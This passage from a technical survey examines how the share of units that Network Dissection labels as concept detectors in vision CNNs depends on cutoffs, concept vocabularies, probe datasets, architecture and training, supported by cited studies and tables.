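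| Sound | 120 / 39 | 48 / 21 | 39 / 17 | 26 / 12 | 2 / 2 |

The claim holds for unique detectors. The networks rank in the order late Places205, early Places205, sound, camera movement at every cutoff, except for a tie for last place at the highest. For the matched share, the claim holds only at cutoffs of 0.04 and above. At 0.025, the sound network overtakes the camera-movement network, and the early Places205 snapshot has two more matched units than the late one.

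Even where the networks stay in the same order, the size of the differences between them depends on the cutoff. The late Places205 network has about twice as many detectors as the sound network at the original cutoff, 1.4 times as many at 0.025 and more than eight times as many at 0.095. A statement such as "twice as many interpretable units" is therefore true only at a particular cutoff. This test also covers only AlexNets, so it can't confirm the published ranking of architectures, which puts ResNet first, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet.

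### Measures that use every cutoff

One alternative is to plot the matched share against the cutoff and take the area under the curve, which equals the average best score across units. For example, a unit with a best score of 0.07 counts as matched at every cutoff from 0 to 0.07, so it adds 0.07 divided by the number of units to the area. Calculated from the rounded lists, the area is about 0.041 for the late Places205 network, 0.038 for the early snapshot, and 0.029 for both the camera movement and sound networks. The difference between those last two, which had 60 and 48 detectors, disappears on this measure.

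Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Semantic Bottlenecks*, developed a more elaborate version called the Area Under inspectability Curve (AUiC). They replace the IoU with the mIoU, the average of the IoU for the concept's pixels and the IoU for all other pixels. For each pair of unit and concept, they choose the activation threshold that gives the highest mIoU, rather than fixing it in advance. They then keep each unit's best concept, calculate the share of units above every mIoU cutoff from 0.5 to 1, and double the area under the resulting curve so that the score runs from 0 to 1.

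The lower limit is 0.5 because an empty mask scores close to that for a small concept, since it correctly leaves the background unmarked. The AUiC is twice the amount by which a unit's best mIoU exceeds 0.5, averaged over all units.

Losch and colleagues tested networks that label street scenes pixel by pixel. With Broden's concepts, excluding scenes, the later layers of the ordinary networks had an AUiC below 0.05. Layers they trained to represent particular concepts reached up to 0.2. They argue that the original measure gives "a false sense of security" at its upper end, because a network can have a matched share of 100% even if every unit scores only slightly above 0.04. Such a network would have an AUiC close to 0.

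The AUiC doesn't replace the matched share, though, because layers with very different numbers of matching units can have the same AUiC. A layer of 100 units that each have an mIoU of 0.55 has an AUiC of 0.10, and so does a layer with ten units at 1.0 and ninety at 0.5. The full curve would distinguish the two layers.

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) removes the activation threshold. Its method, INVERT, ranks images by how strongly they activate a unit and computes the AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept ranks above a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 means no relation and 1 means perfect separation. High AUCs usually go with high IoUs, but one ResNet18 unit had an IoU of 0 for "ocean" even though ocean scenes were among the images with the highest average activation. This can happen if the unit is moderately active across the whole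 picture but no position reaches the top 0.5% of its activations. The AUC doesn't depend on where in the image a unit responds.

### Changing the top 0.5%

The activation threshold received less attention than the 0.04 cutoff, but it can affect the share of units matched to a concept just as much. Losch and colleagues found an extreme case in a layer whose units they had designed to output only 0 or 1. If a unit outputs 1 at 5% of positions, no threshold can select its top 0.5%. The method may set the threshold at 1, which no output exceeds, leaving the mask empty. With the default settings, Network Dissection assigned a concept to 4 of the layer's 25 units, while Losch and colleagues' own procedure assigned one to 20.

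They also averaged each unit's mIoU over all activation thresholds instead of choosing the best threshold for each unit. In ordinary networks, this left only 3% to 10% of the AUiC, depending on the layer. A unit may therefore match its concept only within a narrow range of thresholds.

A high activation threshold generally makes units look more selective, because it excludes most of their responses to other things. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) reports how often neurons activate for images that lack their labelled concept. For nine concepts or pairs of concepts, tested on images from Google, between 28% and 85% of these images produced some activation. At a threshold of 60%, the range was 0.2% to 2.9%.

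Some methods are less sensitive to their cutoffs. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) labels units from images whose activation is high relative to the unit's median. When the researchers varied the required ratio from 4 to 12, one of their measures of label quality stayed between 0.78 and 0.80. But all these settings keep the most strongly activating images, so the result provides little information about the weaker responses.

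To study those responses directly, La Rosa and colleagues first widened the mask step by step from the top 0.5% to the top 50% for 100 units. They labelled the units with compositional explanations, an extension of Network Dissection that can label a unit with a formula such as "blue OR sky". As the mask grew, colours became more common among the labels and objects less common.

The ceiling described above offers a partial explanation, since a larger mask favours larger concepts. La Rosa and colleagues argue that mask size is not a sufficient explanation, partly because they expect a larger mask to help small concepts too. That expectation is doubtful, because once the mask is larger than the concept, the highest possible score is *c/m*, which falls as the mask grows. Their other evidence is better. Colours and objects have similar average areas but changed in opposite directions, and equal-sized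 ranges from the top and bottom of the activations produced different labels. They conclude that units respond to different concepts at different levels of activation.

In their main experiment, they used a clustering algorithm to divide each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and found the best formula of up to three concepts for each. These are the averages for the ResNet18, with the share of *unspecialised* ranges in a random sample of 128 units:

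| Activation range | IoU | Precision | Recall | Unspecialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 54% | 34% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 18% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 16% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 22% | 18% | 0% |

A range is unspecialised if its label is a default such as "black OR blue OR grey", which recurs across many units. La Rosa and colleagues recognised these labels as defaults because untrained networks got the same kind of label in every range. In a DenseNet layer without a ReLU, where activations can be negative, the middle range was unspecialised 95% of the time, so default labels seem to occur where activations are near zero.

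The lowest range has both the highest IoU and the least informative labels because the masks and the labeled areas are large. A mask scattered at random over a third of the pixels would score 0.25 against a label that covers half of them, so a cutoff of 0.04 would accept nearly anything here. That cutoff has its usual meaning only when the mask is small, and anyone who changes the activation threshold also has to choose a new IoU cutoff.

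The network uses the weaker activations, so ignoring them isn't safe either. Removing the top 0.5% of a unit's activations changed 12.9% of the network's predictions. Removing any one of ranges 2 to 5 changed between 11.6% and 13.8%, and removing the lowest range changed 9.7%.

La Rosa and colleagues also inspected the labels of 128 units by hand. Earlier researchers, looking at the highest activations, had judged 31% of units to be polysemantic. Over all five ranges, about 85% were polysemantic, and only about 15% had related labels in every range. One unit's labels included windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges, while another responded to streets in increasingly specific settings.

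The 85% figure probably overestimates the share of units with several distinct meanings. One unrelated label in any range is enough for a unit to be counted, and default labels could count as unrelated. La Rosa and colleagues observed that weaker activations often cover the surroundings of the object that produces the strongest ones, so a different label may only describe an object's usual background. They call the judgement of whether labels are related subjective and the numbers an indication.

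## How much does the figure depend on the list of concepts?

A unit can pass the IoU cutoff only with a concept on the list. If the list has no word for what a unit responds to, the unit either gets no match or gets the label of something else. The matched share doesn't distinguish units that are unmatched because their concept is missing from units that respond to nothing in particular. The share therefore depends on the words in Broden and the images that illustrate them. In one experiment, about half of a group of matched units got a very different label when the researchers swapped one part of Broden for another.

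### Things that Broden has no word for

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, examined the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, which has 512 units. One unit responds to vertical rails. Broden has no label for these, so the best formula they could build from its labels was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". In a random sample of 128 units, they judged that 28 (22%) each respond to a single visual pattern even though the words in their formulas have no obvious connection.

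Network Dissection allows only one concept per unit, but it may still count such a unit as a detector because the cutoff is so low. Suppose that a unit's mask falls equally on *k* kinds of object, each covering as many pixels as the mask. The overlap with each kind is 1/*k* of the mask, so

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{1/k}{2 - 1/k} = \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

With three kinds of object, the score is 0.20. With twelve it is 0.043, which still counts as a match, and the unit goes unmatched only with thirteen or more. A concept missing from the list can therefore easily lead to a wrong label instead of no label. For example, Network Dissection labels unit 106 in the same ResNet-18 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, but Mu and Andreas found that it responds to sports grounds in general, including baseball fields and tennis courts.

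Zhou and colleagues mention "the corner of a room" as a concept that Broden lacks. They also warn about units that are more specific than any Broden label, such as one for the legs of wooden stools. A unit's IoU can't be higher than its recall, so if the stool-leg unit covers only 3% of all chair pixels, its IoU for "chair" is at most 0.03. That is too low to count as a match, even if all of the unit's strongest responses fall on chairs.

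Early layers have a problem of their own. They mostly respond to edges, lines, curves and patches of colour. Broden has eleven colour names but no category for shapes, and its nearest labels for a set of lines are textures such as "banded" and "grid". Zhou and colleagues showed raters the image patches that most activate an AlexNet unit, together with either a phrase written by a person or the label from Network Dissection. The raters did not know which was which. For units that people had found interpretable, the average share of raters who accepted the description was:

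| Layer | Phrase written by a person | Network Dissection label |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 91% | 71% |

The gap is 45 percentage points in the first layer and 20 in the last. Words missing from the concept list explain only part of it. In conv4, a unit that people described as "horizontal lines" was labeled "crosswalk", which is consistent with the list lacking a word for that shape. But another unit that people described as "windows" was labeled "chequered", even though Broden includes windows.

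### A vocabulary drawn mostly from scenes

All of Broden's scene labels, and many of its object and part labels, come from ADE, a collection of labelled photographs of places. Mu and Andreas count 1,105 concepts in the ADE images, compared with 1,197 in all of Broden. Most of the other 92 are probably Broden's 47 textures and 32 materials, which come from other datasets. If so, the two Pascal datasets added at most about a dozen concepts that ADE lacked.

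ImageNet's 1,000 classes fit this vocabulary poorly. They include more than a hundred breeds of dog, for which Broden has only the word "dog". This complicates Zhou and colleagues' well-known finding that networks trained on Places have more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet. Their explanation is that a scene consists of many objects, so learning to recognize scenes encourages a network to develop object detectors. This is plausible, but the vocabulary alone would also favor Places networks. If a Places network learned forty kinds of furniture and an ImageNet network learned forty breeds of dog equally well, the first could have forty unique detectors and the second only one.

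The matched share is less sensitive to this problem, because a unit for one breed can still count as a dog detector. The ResNet trained on ImageNet fits that pattern. It had 858 object detectors for only 75 objects, and dogs were the most common. But a unit that responds only to a breed making up less than 4% of Broden's dog pixels can't count as a dog detector.

Zhou and colleagues also continued training a Places365 AlexNet on ImageNet. Several units turned into dog detectors, and the number of unique object detectors slowly fell. The network may have ended up with fewer distinct object units, or some units may have switched from objects that Broden labels separately to dog breeds, which it doesn't. A probe dataset with separate pixel labels for ImageNet's classes would help decide between these explanations.

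The images may favour Places networks too. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, reset the final layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 and retrained that layer on a probe dataset to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained network matched the original predictions 75.7% of the time with ADE20k, the version of ADE in Broden, and 63.7% with Pascal. The researchers take this as a sign that ADE20k is more like the network's training data. Part of the gap may be due to size, since ADE20k has 19,733 images and Pascal has 10,103.

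### Shorter, longer and open vocabularies

Some researchers use only the ADE part of Broden, which has no texture labels. In conv5 of the Places205 AlexNet, 36 of the 99 detectors match textures. Without texture labels, some of those 36 units would match another concept and the rest would match none, so the share of units that match a concept would be between 24.6% and 38.7%. In conv3, where 57 of the 101 detectors match textures, that share could fall from 26.3% to as little as 11.5%.

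La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) compare a short and a long vocabulary in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*. Like La Rosa and colleagues in earlier work, they labelled five ranges of each unit's activations with formulas of up to three concepts. For a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, the mean IoU in the highest range was 0.070 with the 150-class version of ADE20k and 0.098 with the 847-class version. In the four lower ranges, the two versions differed by no more than 0.001. The extra words are mostly names of specific objects, so it makes sense that they help only with the strongest responses, which are also the ones that Network Dissection uses. The 0.070 is an average over 512 units and the 0.098 over a random 50, but the gap is larger than sampling error would usually produce.

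A segmentation network can replace the human annotators, as in the 2020 version of Network Dissection, but this limits the list of concepts to the classes that network has learned. La Rosa and Gilpin tested a poorly matched list by using a segmentation network trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, to label units in a ResNet-50 trained to tell bird species apart. The labels included words like "bird" and "animal", which are correct but don't explain how the network distinguishes species. In the highest range of activations, precision averaged 67% but recall only 3%, and the mean IoU was 0.029. The units were responding to birds, but each covered too little of the total bird area to reach a high IoU.

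Their alternative is open-vocabulary segmentation, in which the researcher supplies any list of words and a model assigns each pixel to the word that fits it best. With a list of species, colours and phrases such as "blue bird's wing", the mean IoU for the same units and images rose to 0.077. The segmentation model also changed, so the words may not account for all of the improvement. These figures are averages for formulas and can't be converted into a share of units that match a concept. They do suggest that a network's units can look much less interpretable when the vocabulary is too general.

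On the Places365 network, open-vocabulary segmentation scored about as well as human labels (0.079 against 0.070 in the highest range). But the two sets of explanations shared only 56% of their labels in that range. Some differences are trivial, such as "CD player" versus "video player". Others are mistakes by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines.

Open vocabularies don't entirely solve the problem of missing concepts. The segmentation model labels every pixel with a word from the list, so it mislabels an object that isn't listed unless the object falls under a general word such as "background" or "other". Each pixel also gets only one word per list, so it can't be labelled both "cat" and "animal" unless the researcher puts those words on separate lists. La Rosa and Gilpin add that current models are weak on abstract concepts such as patterns, because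 their developers tuned them for objects. The shapes and textures that early layers detect therefore remain difficult to label.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) does not use pixel labels. It starts with the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and looks for the ones that activate a unit most. A language model then proposes a new concept, and an image generator produces five pictures of it. The concept's score is the unit's average activation on those pictures. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a more general label, the concept with the highest score becomes the unit's label. For one unit, the label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting".

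In LINE, the winning label was one of the language model's proposals for 25% of units on average, and for up to 44% in some cases. Eleven random additions to a list of 1,000 would be expected to win only about 1% of the time, so the proposals are much better than random guesses. This is good evidence that even a list of 1,000 concepts often lacks the best available description. But LINE labels every unit, with no cutoff for a poor match, so it doesn't measure what share of units match a concept. It also depends on its starting vocabulary. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that it failed to find "graduation attire" for one unit because it started from ImageNet classes unrelated to that concept.

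### The same network with different images

Ramaswamy and colleagues ran Network Dissection twice on their ResNet-18, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal. They list 123 units that passed the 0.04 cutoff both times, or 24% of the layer's 512. Many of these had very different labels in the two runs: 60 according to the main text and 69 according to the appendix, which is 49% or 56%. Some examples are:

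| Unit | Label with ADE20k | Label with Pascal | IoU with ADE20k | IoU with Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 318 | computer | TV | 0.079 | 0.251 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |
| 384 | washer | bicycle | 0.043 | 0.201 |

Only the first of these pairs counts as similar. With Pascal, eleven of the 123 units match "bus". With ADE20k, two of those eleven match "autobus", and the other nine match concepts such as "bookcase", "field" and "bridge".

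Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the labels differ because the datasets contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. The activation threshold probably adds to the difference, because Network Dissection sets it anew for each probe dataset. If the dataset doesn't contain what the unit responds to most, the threshold drops, and the mask marks weaker responses to something else.

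They also concluded that most of the units with two labels are not polysemantic, because only 7 of the 69 scored above 0.04 for both of their concepts. This is weak evidence, since even a unit that responds to horses will score low for "horse" on a dataset with few horses. Unit 239's score of 0.171 on Pascal means that at least 17% of its mask there falls on horses, and on ADE20k at least 7% of its mask falls on pool tables. The unit therefore responds to both to some extent, though one response may be much weaker than the other.

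La Rosa and Gilpin found a more extreme case when they showed ADE20k to the bird network. The labels with the best scores included "pool table" (IoU 0.328) and "car" (0.22). The network's training data had labels for neither, and La Rosa and Gilpin describe both matches as hallucinations. Yet 0.328 is higher than any score Bau and colleagues chose to display on their project page. A high IoU alone therefore doesn't show that a network has learned a concept for its task. The concept may only resemble something the network did learn.

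La Rosa and Gilpin also tested 50 units of the Places365 network on six datasets with human labels. The mean IoU in the highest range of activations was:

| Probe dataset | Mean IoU |
|---|---|
| ADE20k, 847 classes | 0.098 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.078 |
| Pascal-Context, 459 classes | 0.077 |
| Pascal VOC | 0.077 |
| Mapillary Vistas (street scenes) | 0.053 |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 0.050 |

The highest mean is almost twice the lowest, even though every row uses the same network and units. The images and the list of concepts both change from row to row, as they do between ADE20k and Pascal, so neither experiment can separate their effects.

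Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, kept the list of concepts fixed but added random noise to the Broden images, then dissected a VGG-16 trained on Places365. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 changed the labels of 6.1% of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer. At 0.05, where the pictures still look the same to a person, it changed 17.6%. Fewer labels changed in earlier layers at that noise level, with 6.1% in conv4_3 and 0.8% in conv3_3. The 28% in the paper's abstract is for MILAN, a different method that writes a short description of each unit.

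Deliberate changes have a much larger effect. Srivastava and colleagues adjusted fewer than 10% of the images to weaken a unit's response to its current concept and strengthen its response to another. They could change the labels of 96% of the units they tested in the last layer without changing any pixel value by more than 4/255. They changed one unit's label from "bus" to "bed" by altering 2,532 of Broden's 63,296 images.

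This mainly concerns anyone who relies on a probe dataset supplied by someone else. The random noise matters more for the matched share, though its effect may be small. A unit whose label changes from "bus" to "bed" can count as a detector both times, so the share could stay at 39% even if many labels changed.

### More concepts give more chances to match

Adding a concept to the list can never lower a unit's best score, as long as the existing pixel labels don't change. The share of matched units can therefore only rise or stay the same as the list grows, even if the new concepts have nothing to do with what the units respond to.

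Suppose that a unit has a probability *p* of passing the cutoff by accident with any one concept, and that the outcomes for different concepts are independent. With *n* concepts, the probability of at least one accidental match is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Chance per concept | 150 concepts | 1,197 concepts | 10,000 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15% | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 11.3% | 63.2% |
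| 1 in 1,000 | 13.9% | 69.8% | almost 100% |

The columns correspond to the short version of ADE20k, the whole of Broden, and the 10,000 most common English words. La Rosa and Gilpin would like to test the last list if computer memory allowed it. If the chance of an accidental match is 1 in 10,000 per concept, such matches are a minor problem with 150 concepts but affect most units with 10,000 concepts.

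Real concepts are not independent. A unit that overlaps with "grass" by accident is also more likely to overlap with "field", so adding "field" to the list raises the chance of an accidental match by less than an independent concept would. When concepts are related in this way, the true probability is lower than the formula gives. Even without independence, the probability is at most *np*, which is 1.2% for 1,197 concepts with a chance of 1 in 100,000 each.

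The chance of an accidental match also varies a great deal between concepts. The detectors in the barely trained AlexNet layer mostly matched large areas or repeating patterns, such as grass and "banded". Adding a hundred rare objects to Broden would probably produce few accidental matches, while a hundred textures might produce many. Knowing the number of concepts is therefore not enough to correct the share, which is another reason to compare it with the share for an untrained network.

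The risk is greater when researchers revise the list after seeing the results. La Rosa and Gilpin noticed that a unit labelled "trade name" seemed to respond to shop windows, so they added the missing words to the list, and the unit's score rose. They argue that a poor suggestion does no harm because the algorithm will discard it. That is reasonable for a single correction, but someone who keeps adding words until a unit passes the cutoff gives it more chances to pass by luck.

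Combining concepts increases the number of candidates much faster. A formula in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) gives about 12 billion possible labels of up to three concepts, using the 1,105 ADE20k concepts and three logical operators. A unit can pass a cutoff of 0.04 much more easily with the best of 12 billion labels than with the best of 1,105.

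## Do architecture and training change the share?

With the same images, concepts and cutoff, Network Dissection matches from 14% to 40% of the units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet, depending on its training. Architecture makes a difference of similar size. But most published comparisons count unique detectors rather than matched units, and the two measures can rank the same networks in opposite orders.

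### Architectures

Zhou and colleagues dissected the last convolutional layer of five architectures, each trained on ImageNet and on Places. ResNet has the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. VGG has the most relative to the number of units in the layer.

The ratio of distinct concepts to units varies between networks mainly because their layers differ so much in width. AlexNet's layer has 256 units, VGG-16's 512, GoogLeNet's 1,024, ResNet-152's 2,048 and DenseNet-161's 2,208. ResNet would need to match four times as many concepts as VGG to have the same ratio. Broden has only 1,197 concepts, so the ratio for a layer of 2,048 units can't exceed about 58%, even if every concept has its own unit. In practice, wide layers fall well short of that limit because many of their units match the same common concepts.

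Width doesn't explain the whole ranking. VGG has half as many units as GoogLeNet but more unique detectors, and DenseNet has the widest layer but comes second. Zhou and colleagues suggest that deeper architectures are more interpretable. That fits AlexNet and ResNet, but GoogLeNet is deeper than VGG-16 and ranks below it.

Neither ranking tells us how common matched units are. For that we need the matched share, which can be calculated for two of the architectures from the object detectors that Zhou and colleagues counted:

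| Network | Trained on | Object detectors | Matched share (objects) | Unique objects | Unique objects per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 of 256 | 19.1% | 21 | 8.2% |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 of 256 | 31.6% | 40 | 15.6% |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 of 2,048 | 41.9% | 75 | 3.7% |
| ResNet | Places | 774 of 2,048 | 37.8% | 84 | 4.1% |

On both datasets, ResNet has a higher matched share than AlexNet but a lower ratio of unique detectors. On ImageNet, ResNet's share is more than twice AlexNet's, while its ratio is less than half of AlexNet's. A reader who mistook the ratio for the share would wrongly conclude that single-object units are rarer in ResNet.

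Narrowing a layer can greatly raise its ratio of distinct objects to units, even if the remaining units don't change. Suppose we keep a random eighth of the Places ResNet's layer, or 256 units. On average, they would include 97 object detectors, so the matched share would still be 37.8%. An object with *n* detectors in the full layer would lose all of them with a probability of about (7/8)ⁿ. If the 774 detectors were spread evenly over the 84 objects, *n* would be 9.2, the probability would be 29%, and the smaller layer would cover about 59 objects. Real layers have an uneven spread, so it would cover fewer. The ratio would rise from 4% to as much as 23%.

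Zhou and colleagues warn that the number of unique detectors may favour large networks, and here it does. The full ResNet layer covers 84 objects, compared with 40 for AlexNet, but by the same calculation it would cover at most about 59 with as many units as AlexNet's. More than half of the gap could therefore come from having more units.

The repeated units in ResNet are not noticeably better or worse matches than the others. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between the number of units that match an object and the average IoU of those units.

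### Earlier and later layers

Going deeper into a network changes what the units match more than it changes how many of them match something. The clearest figures for all five AlexNet layers come from the human descriptions that Zhou and colleagues collected, in which raters accepted or rejected a phrase for each unit. The table gives each type of unit as a share of all the units in the layer:

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
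|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Colour | 38% | 18% | 11% | 5% | 5% |
| Texture | 20% | 21% | 17% | 19% | 9% |
| Object | 2% | 9% | 28% | 33% | 45% |
| Material, part or scene | 0% | 2% | 8% | 10% | 18% |
| All interpretable units | 59% | 49% | 64% | 67% | 76% |

The total share of units that match a concept varies between about half and three quarters of the layer. Object units go from almost none to nearly half, and colour units from more than a third to almost none. Zhou and colleagues applied Network Dissection to AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 and found more object and scene detectors in the later layers of each.

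Network Dissection's shares for conv3 are lower than those found by people but also vary within a fairly narrow range. MIT CSAIL lists 76 of 384 units (19.8%) as detectors, covering 30 concepts, after 27,396 iterations of training on Places205, and 101 units (26.3%), covering 38 concepts, after 300,818 iterations. For an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and Places together, it lists 110 units (28.6%), covering 40 concepts. All three shares are below the 34% to 40% for conv5 in the snapshots of the Places205 network discussed here. But the share doesn't always rise with depth, since the barely trained conv4 had 43%.

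### Wider layers

Bau and colleagues tested the effect of width by tripling AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 units. They also removed the fully connected layers and instead averaged each conv5 unit's map into a single number, feeding the 768 averages directly into the scene prediction. After training on Places365, this network was half a percentage point less accurate than the standard AlexNet, but it had many more detectors and many more unique detectors. Zhou and colleagues later tripled the width of conv2 through conv4 as well and found more unique detectors in every widened layer.

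Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of unique concepts. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate any more concepts, or that only a limited number of concepts may help to classify scenes. A third possibility is that the additional units divide concepts more finely than Broden does, so that units for lawns, meadows and football pitches would all count as "grass".

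The plateau is weak evidence about the matched share. If the number of concepts stays the same while the number of units rises from 768 to 2,048, the ratio of unique detectors to units must fall by more than 60%. The matched share could also fall, or it could stay the same if the added units match the same concepts as the old ones, as many of ResNet's do.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of width, because the wide network has new final layers too. These connect each unit's average directly to the scene classes, which may lead units to respond to things typical of particular scenes, however many units there are. A network with the new final layers and the original 256 units would separate the two effects, but Bau and colleagues compared the wide network only with the standard AlexNet.

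### Scenes, objects and captions

On their project page, Bau and colleagues rank Places365 first, Places205 second and ImageNet third by the number of unique detectors that training on each produces. Places365 ranks above Places205 although it has fewer photographs (1.6 million against 2.4 million), and ImageNet ranks last although it has the most classes (1,000).

The effect of training data on the matched share depends on the architecture. Switching from ImageNet to Places raises AlexNet's share of object detectors from 19% to 32% but lowers ResNet's from 42% to 38% (see the earlier table). Zhou, Bau and Torralba write that more object detectors emerge with Places when the architecture stays the same. Their ResNet counts support this for unique objects (84 with Places, 75 with ImageNet) but not for units (774 with Places, 858 with ImageNet). Broden's bias towards scenes and its single label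 for all dogs may explain part of both results.

A network can also develop object detectors without a category label for each image. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to provide the input for a captioning model, using COCO photographs with five captions each. Many units in its last convolutional layer became object detectors. This supervision is weaker than category labels only in form, because captions name objects and the network still learns which words go with which pictures.

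### Networks trained without labels

In self-supervised learning, a network has to predict answers that come from the images themselves, such as the colours of a photograph shown in grey, the original arrangement of a cut-up picture, or the sound that goes with a video frame. Zhou and colleagues dissected networks trained on twelve such tasks, and all but one of the networks were based on AlexNet. None had nearly as many unique detectors as networks trained on ImageNet or Places.

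The lists from MIT CSAIL can be used to compare the matched shares and see where the differences come from. MIT CSAIL lists 48 detectors for the network trained on sound and 60 for the one trained on camera movement ("learning by moving"), both of which appeared in the comparison of cutoffs. It lists 37 for a second task based on camera movement, called "egomotion".

| AlexNet conv5 trained on | Detectors | Matched share | Unique detectors | Textures and colours | All other categories |
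|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places205, 2.4 million iterations | 99 | 38.7% | 61 | 37 | 62 |
| Sound | 48 | 18.8% | 21 | 37 | 11 |
| Learning by moving | 60 | 23.4% | 16 | 51 | 9 |
| Egomotion | 37 | 14.5% | 13 | 33 | 4 |

Bau and colleagues describe self-supervised networks as having many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. In the sound network, texture detectors are numerous only relative to other kinds, since it has the same number of texture and colour detectors as the Places205 network. The difference in matched share between the two comes entirely from objects, parts, scenes and materials, which account for 62 units in the Places205 network and 11 in the sound network.

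Detectors in these networks also share concepts more often. In the learning-by-moving network, 21 of the 60 detectors match "lined" or "banded". In the egomotion network, 9 of the 37 match "veined".

Bau and colleagues suggest that units come to represent whatever the training task requires. A network trained to colour grey photographs has almost no colour detectors, which is unsurprising because its input contains no colour. The sound network has detectors for cars and heads, which fits the hypothesis because cars and people make recognizable sounds. The hypothesis is harder to test on the learning-by-moving network, which has eleven colour detectors, compared with one in the Places205 network. Colour may help to match points between two views of a scene, but the task doesn't obviously require it.

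Networks with more unique object detectors also tend to provide better features for other tasks. Zhou and colleagues found this by feeding the last convolutional layer of each network into a linear classifier and measuring its accuracy on several other image collections. But the supervised and self-supervised networks form two separate clusters in these results, so much of the correlation may just reflect the gap between the two groups. Within the supervised group, the ResNet trained on ImageNet was the most accurate on a set of photographs of human actions, although it has fewer unique object detectors than the ResNet trained on Places365.

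These self-supervised tasks date from 2015 to 2017, and later methods produce much better features, so the figures of 14% to 23% may not be typical of self-supervision today. Nobody appears to have published a matched share based on IoU for a modern self-supervised network.

### The same layer over the course of training

The training history of conv5 in the Places205 AlexNet is the clearest example of what the matched share leaves out. By iteration 12,164, the network had processed 3.1 million photographs, a little more than one pass through its training set, and MIT CSAIL lists 88 of conv5's 256 units as detectors. After another 2.4 million iterations, 99 units were detectors.

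| | Iteration 12,164 | Iteration 2,400,818 |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors | 88 of 256 | 99 of 256 |
| Matched share | 34.4% | 38.7% |
| Unique detectors | 29 | 61 |
| Detectors per concept | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Object detectors | 49 | 51 |
| Different objects | 16 | 31 |
| Texture detectors | 24 | 36 |
| Scene detectors | 12 | 5 |
| Part detectors | 0 | 4 |
| Most units with the same label | 10 ("grass" and "mountain snowy") | 6 ("tree") |

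The matched share rises by only about four percentage points while the number of concepts more than doubles. The contrast is sharper for objects, where the layer gains two detectors but the number of objects detected nearly doubles.

A unit can change from one concept to another without affecting the share. Ten units match "grass" in the early snapshot, and five of them still do at the end. Unit 2 has changed from "grass" to "tree", and unit 249 from "mountain snowy" to "tree". The share also stays the same when a match becomes closer. Unit 74 matches "car" in both snapshots, but its IoU rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

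As with the barely trained conv4, the matched share doesn't show how far training has separated concepts. Two networks with the same share may differ as much as these two snapshots. The number of unique detectors does show this difference, but it has to be read together with the layer's width, as the comparison of architectures showed.

Zhou and colleagues followed some units through training and saw several change from a simple concept to a more specific one. Units 74 and 108 responded to roads before they became detectors for cars and airplanes. But Zhou and colleagues found no evidence that conv5 units generally act as texture or material detectors before they become object or part detectors.

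*Concept-Monitor* (Khan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) describes a different progression in a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. After one pass through the training set, the units in its last group of layers responded to lines, patterns and textures. Units that matched objects or scenes appeared only later. Khan and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect, which labels units using a model trained on images and text, but they report that Network Dissection gave consistent results.

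The disagreement may be partly about what counts as an object. The AlexNet has 49 object detectors at iteration 12,164, and 40 of them match grass, sky, roads, ceilings, water, mountains, trees, sea or floors. These are object categories in Broden, but someone looking at the images could reasonably describe many of the units as texture detectors.

Khan and colleagues also offer a measure that would reflect the increase in variety. They place every unit and every Broden label in a common space of word meanings, then average the distance from each label to its nearest unit. A lower average means that the units cover more of the vocabulary. The average was 0.38 for a properly trained ResNet-18 and 0.47 for one trained with such a high learning rate that its accuracy reached only 3%. Like the number of unique detectors, this average measures coverage, not how many units match a concept.

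### Random seeds, dropout and batch normalization

A difference of a few percentage points between two networks means little if retraining the same network would produce a similar difference. To check this, Bau and colleagues trained three more copies of the Places205 AlexNet from different random starting weights. All three reached an accuracy of about 50.0% and had similar numbers of detectors and unique detectors. This suggests that retraining changes AlexNet's counts little, but the comparisons between architectures use one network for each combination of architecture and dataset.

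They also changed two parts of the training procedure, one at a time:

| Variant | Accuracy | Effect on conv5 |
|---|---|---|
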